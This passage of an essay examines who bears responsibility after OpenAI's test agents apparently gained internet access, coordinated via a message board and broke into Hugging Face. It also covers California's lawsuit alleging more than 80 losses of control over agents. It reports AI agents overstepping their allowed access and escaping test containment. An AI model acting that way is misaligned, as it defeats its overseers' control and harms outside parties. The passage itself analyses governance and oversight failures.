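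The evidence better fits the problem of many hands. One team saw the internet access in May, other staff saw the message board in June, and OpenAI writes that in early July the significance of the agents' communication was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Perhaps no single person knew enough to recognise the danger. Someone was still responsible for getting this information to whoever approved the restart, but it is unclear who.

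Naming one person to accept the risk might have helped. Before the tests resumed, that person would have had to sign a statement, with the June and July findings attached, accepting the risk that the agents would get out by another route. They might still have approved, but they would have had good reason to ask whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before. OpenAI now plans to "clarify decision rights" in such incidents, including who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it, which suggests that these rights were unclear in July.

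### What California alleges

On 16 November 2026 the California Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it oversees. The complaint rests on "information and belief", the usual legal phrase for claims that a plaintiff believes but has not yet proved. Its main allegations are that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how closely it controlled its tests.

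Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to the complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total doesn't measure how serious the incidents were, since a loss of control could be anything from a blocked attempt to reach a website to another break-in. Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents. But if senior staff knew of dozens before July, it would be much harder to call the attack unexpected.

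OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone (2026) that the state appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published. Similar incidents at other developers don't settle whether OpenAI took reasonable care, and if anything, a known problem is easier to foresee.

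The state relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which is interference with rights that a community shares. The nuisance claim may be difficult because the attack had one main victim, so the state will need to show a continuing danger to the wider public. Xinhua reports that the state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the competition law. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each per defendant, the penalty would be at most $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might instead count violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. The state also wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and orders to change OpenAI's practices. Those orders could matter far more than the penalties.

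At a press conference reported in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026), Bonta said "OpenAI is responsible" and rejected the idea of passing the blame to machines. That answers Nissenbaum's worry about the computer as scapegoat, but it doesn't solve the problem of many hands, because OpenAI consists of thousands of people and the complaint names none of them as a defendant. The complaint does list 100 unnamed "Does", a common device that lets a plaintiff add people or companies later. By contrast, the Florida Attorney General is trying to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable in a separate suit over harm to the state's residents.

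### Who accepted the risk

The published accounts leave open several questions about the people who ran the tests:

- Who decided that the network controls were strong enough to test these models with safeguards off?
- Did anyone more senior than the on-call staff hear about the alert of 27 June before the tests resumed?
- Who approved the restart on 7 July, and had they seen what other teams noticed in May and June?
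- Did the Safety Advisory Group, the board's safety committee or the chief executive have any part in these decisions before 20 July?
- Did anybody object?

Nobody may have accepted the risk. Staff may have repaired the server and restarted the tests as routine work, without considering what danger remained. OpenAI's framework deals mainly with releases and with models that cross its capability thresholds, so it may not have required anyone to sign off on the restart. If so, whoever decided which activities needed formal approval is partly at fault.

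The answers would also affect the directors' legal position. OpenAI had a safety committee, so shareholders could hardly argue that it had no system of oversight. They would need evidence that directors knew of the warnings and consciously ignored them. If the warnings reached only the on-call staff, the directors are probably safe from such a claim this time, but after a second break-in they would find it much harder to claim they didn't know.

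California's suit may produce some of the missing evidence, because the state can demand internal messages and question witnesses under oath. A settlement could end the case before any of that evidence became public. To prevent this, the state could require OpenAI, as a condition of any settlement, to publish a record of who approved the restart, what they knew and whether anyone disagreed.
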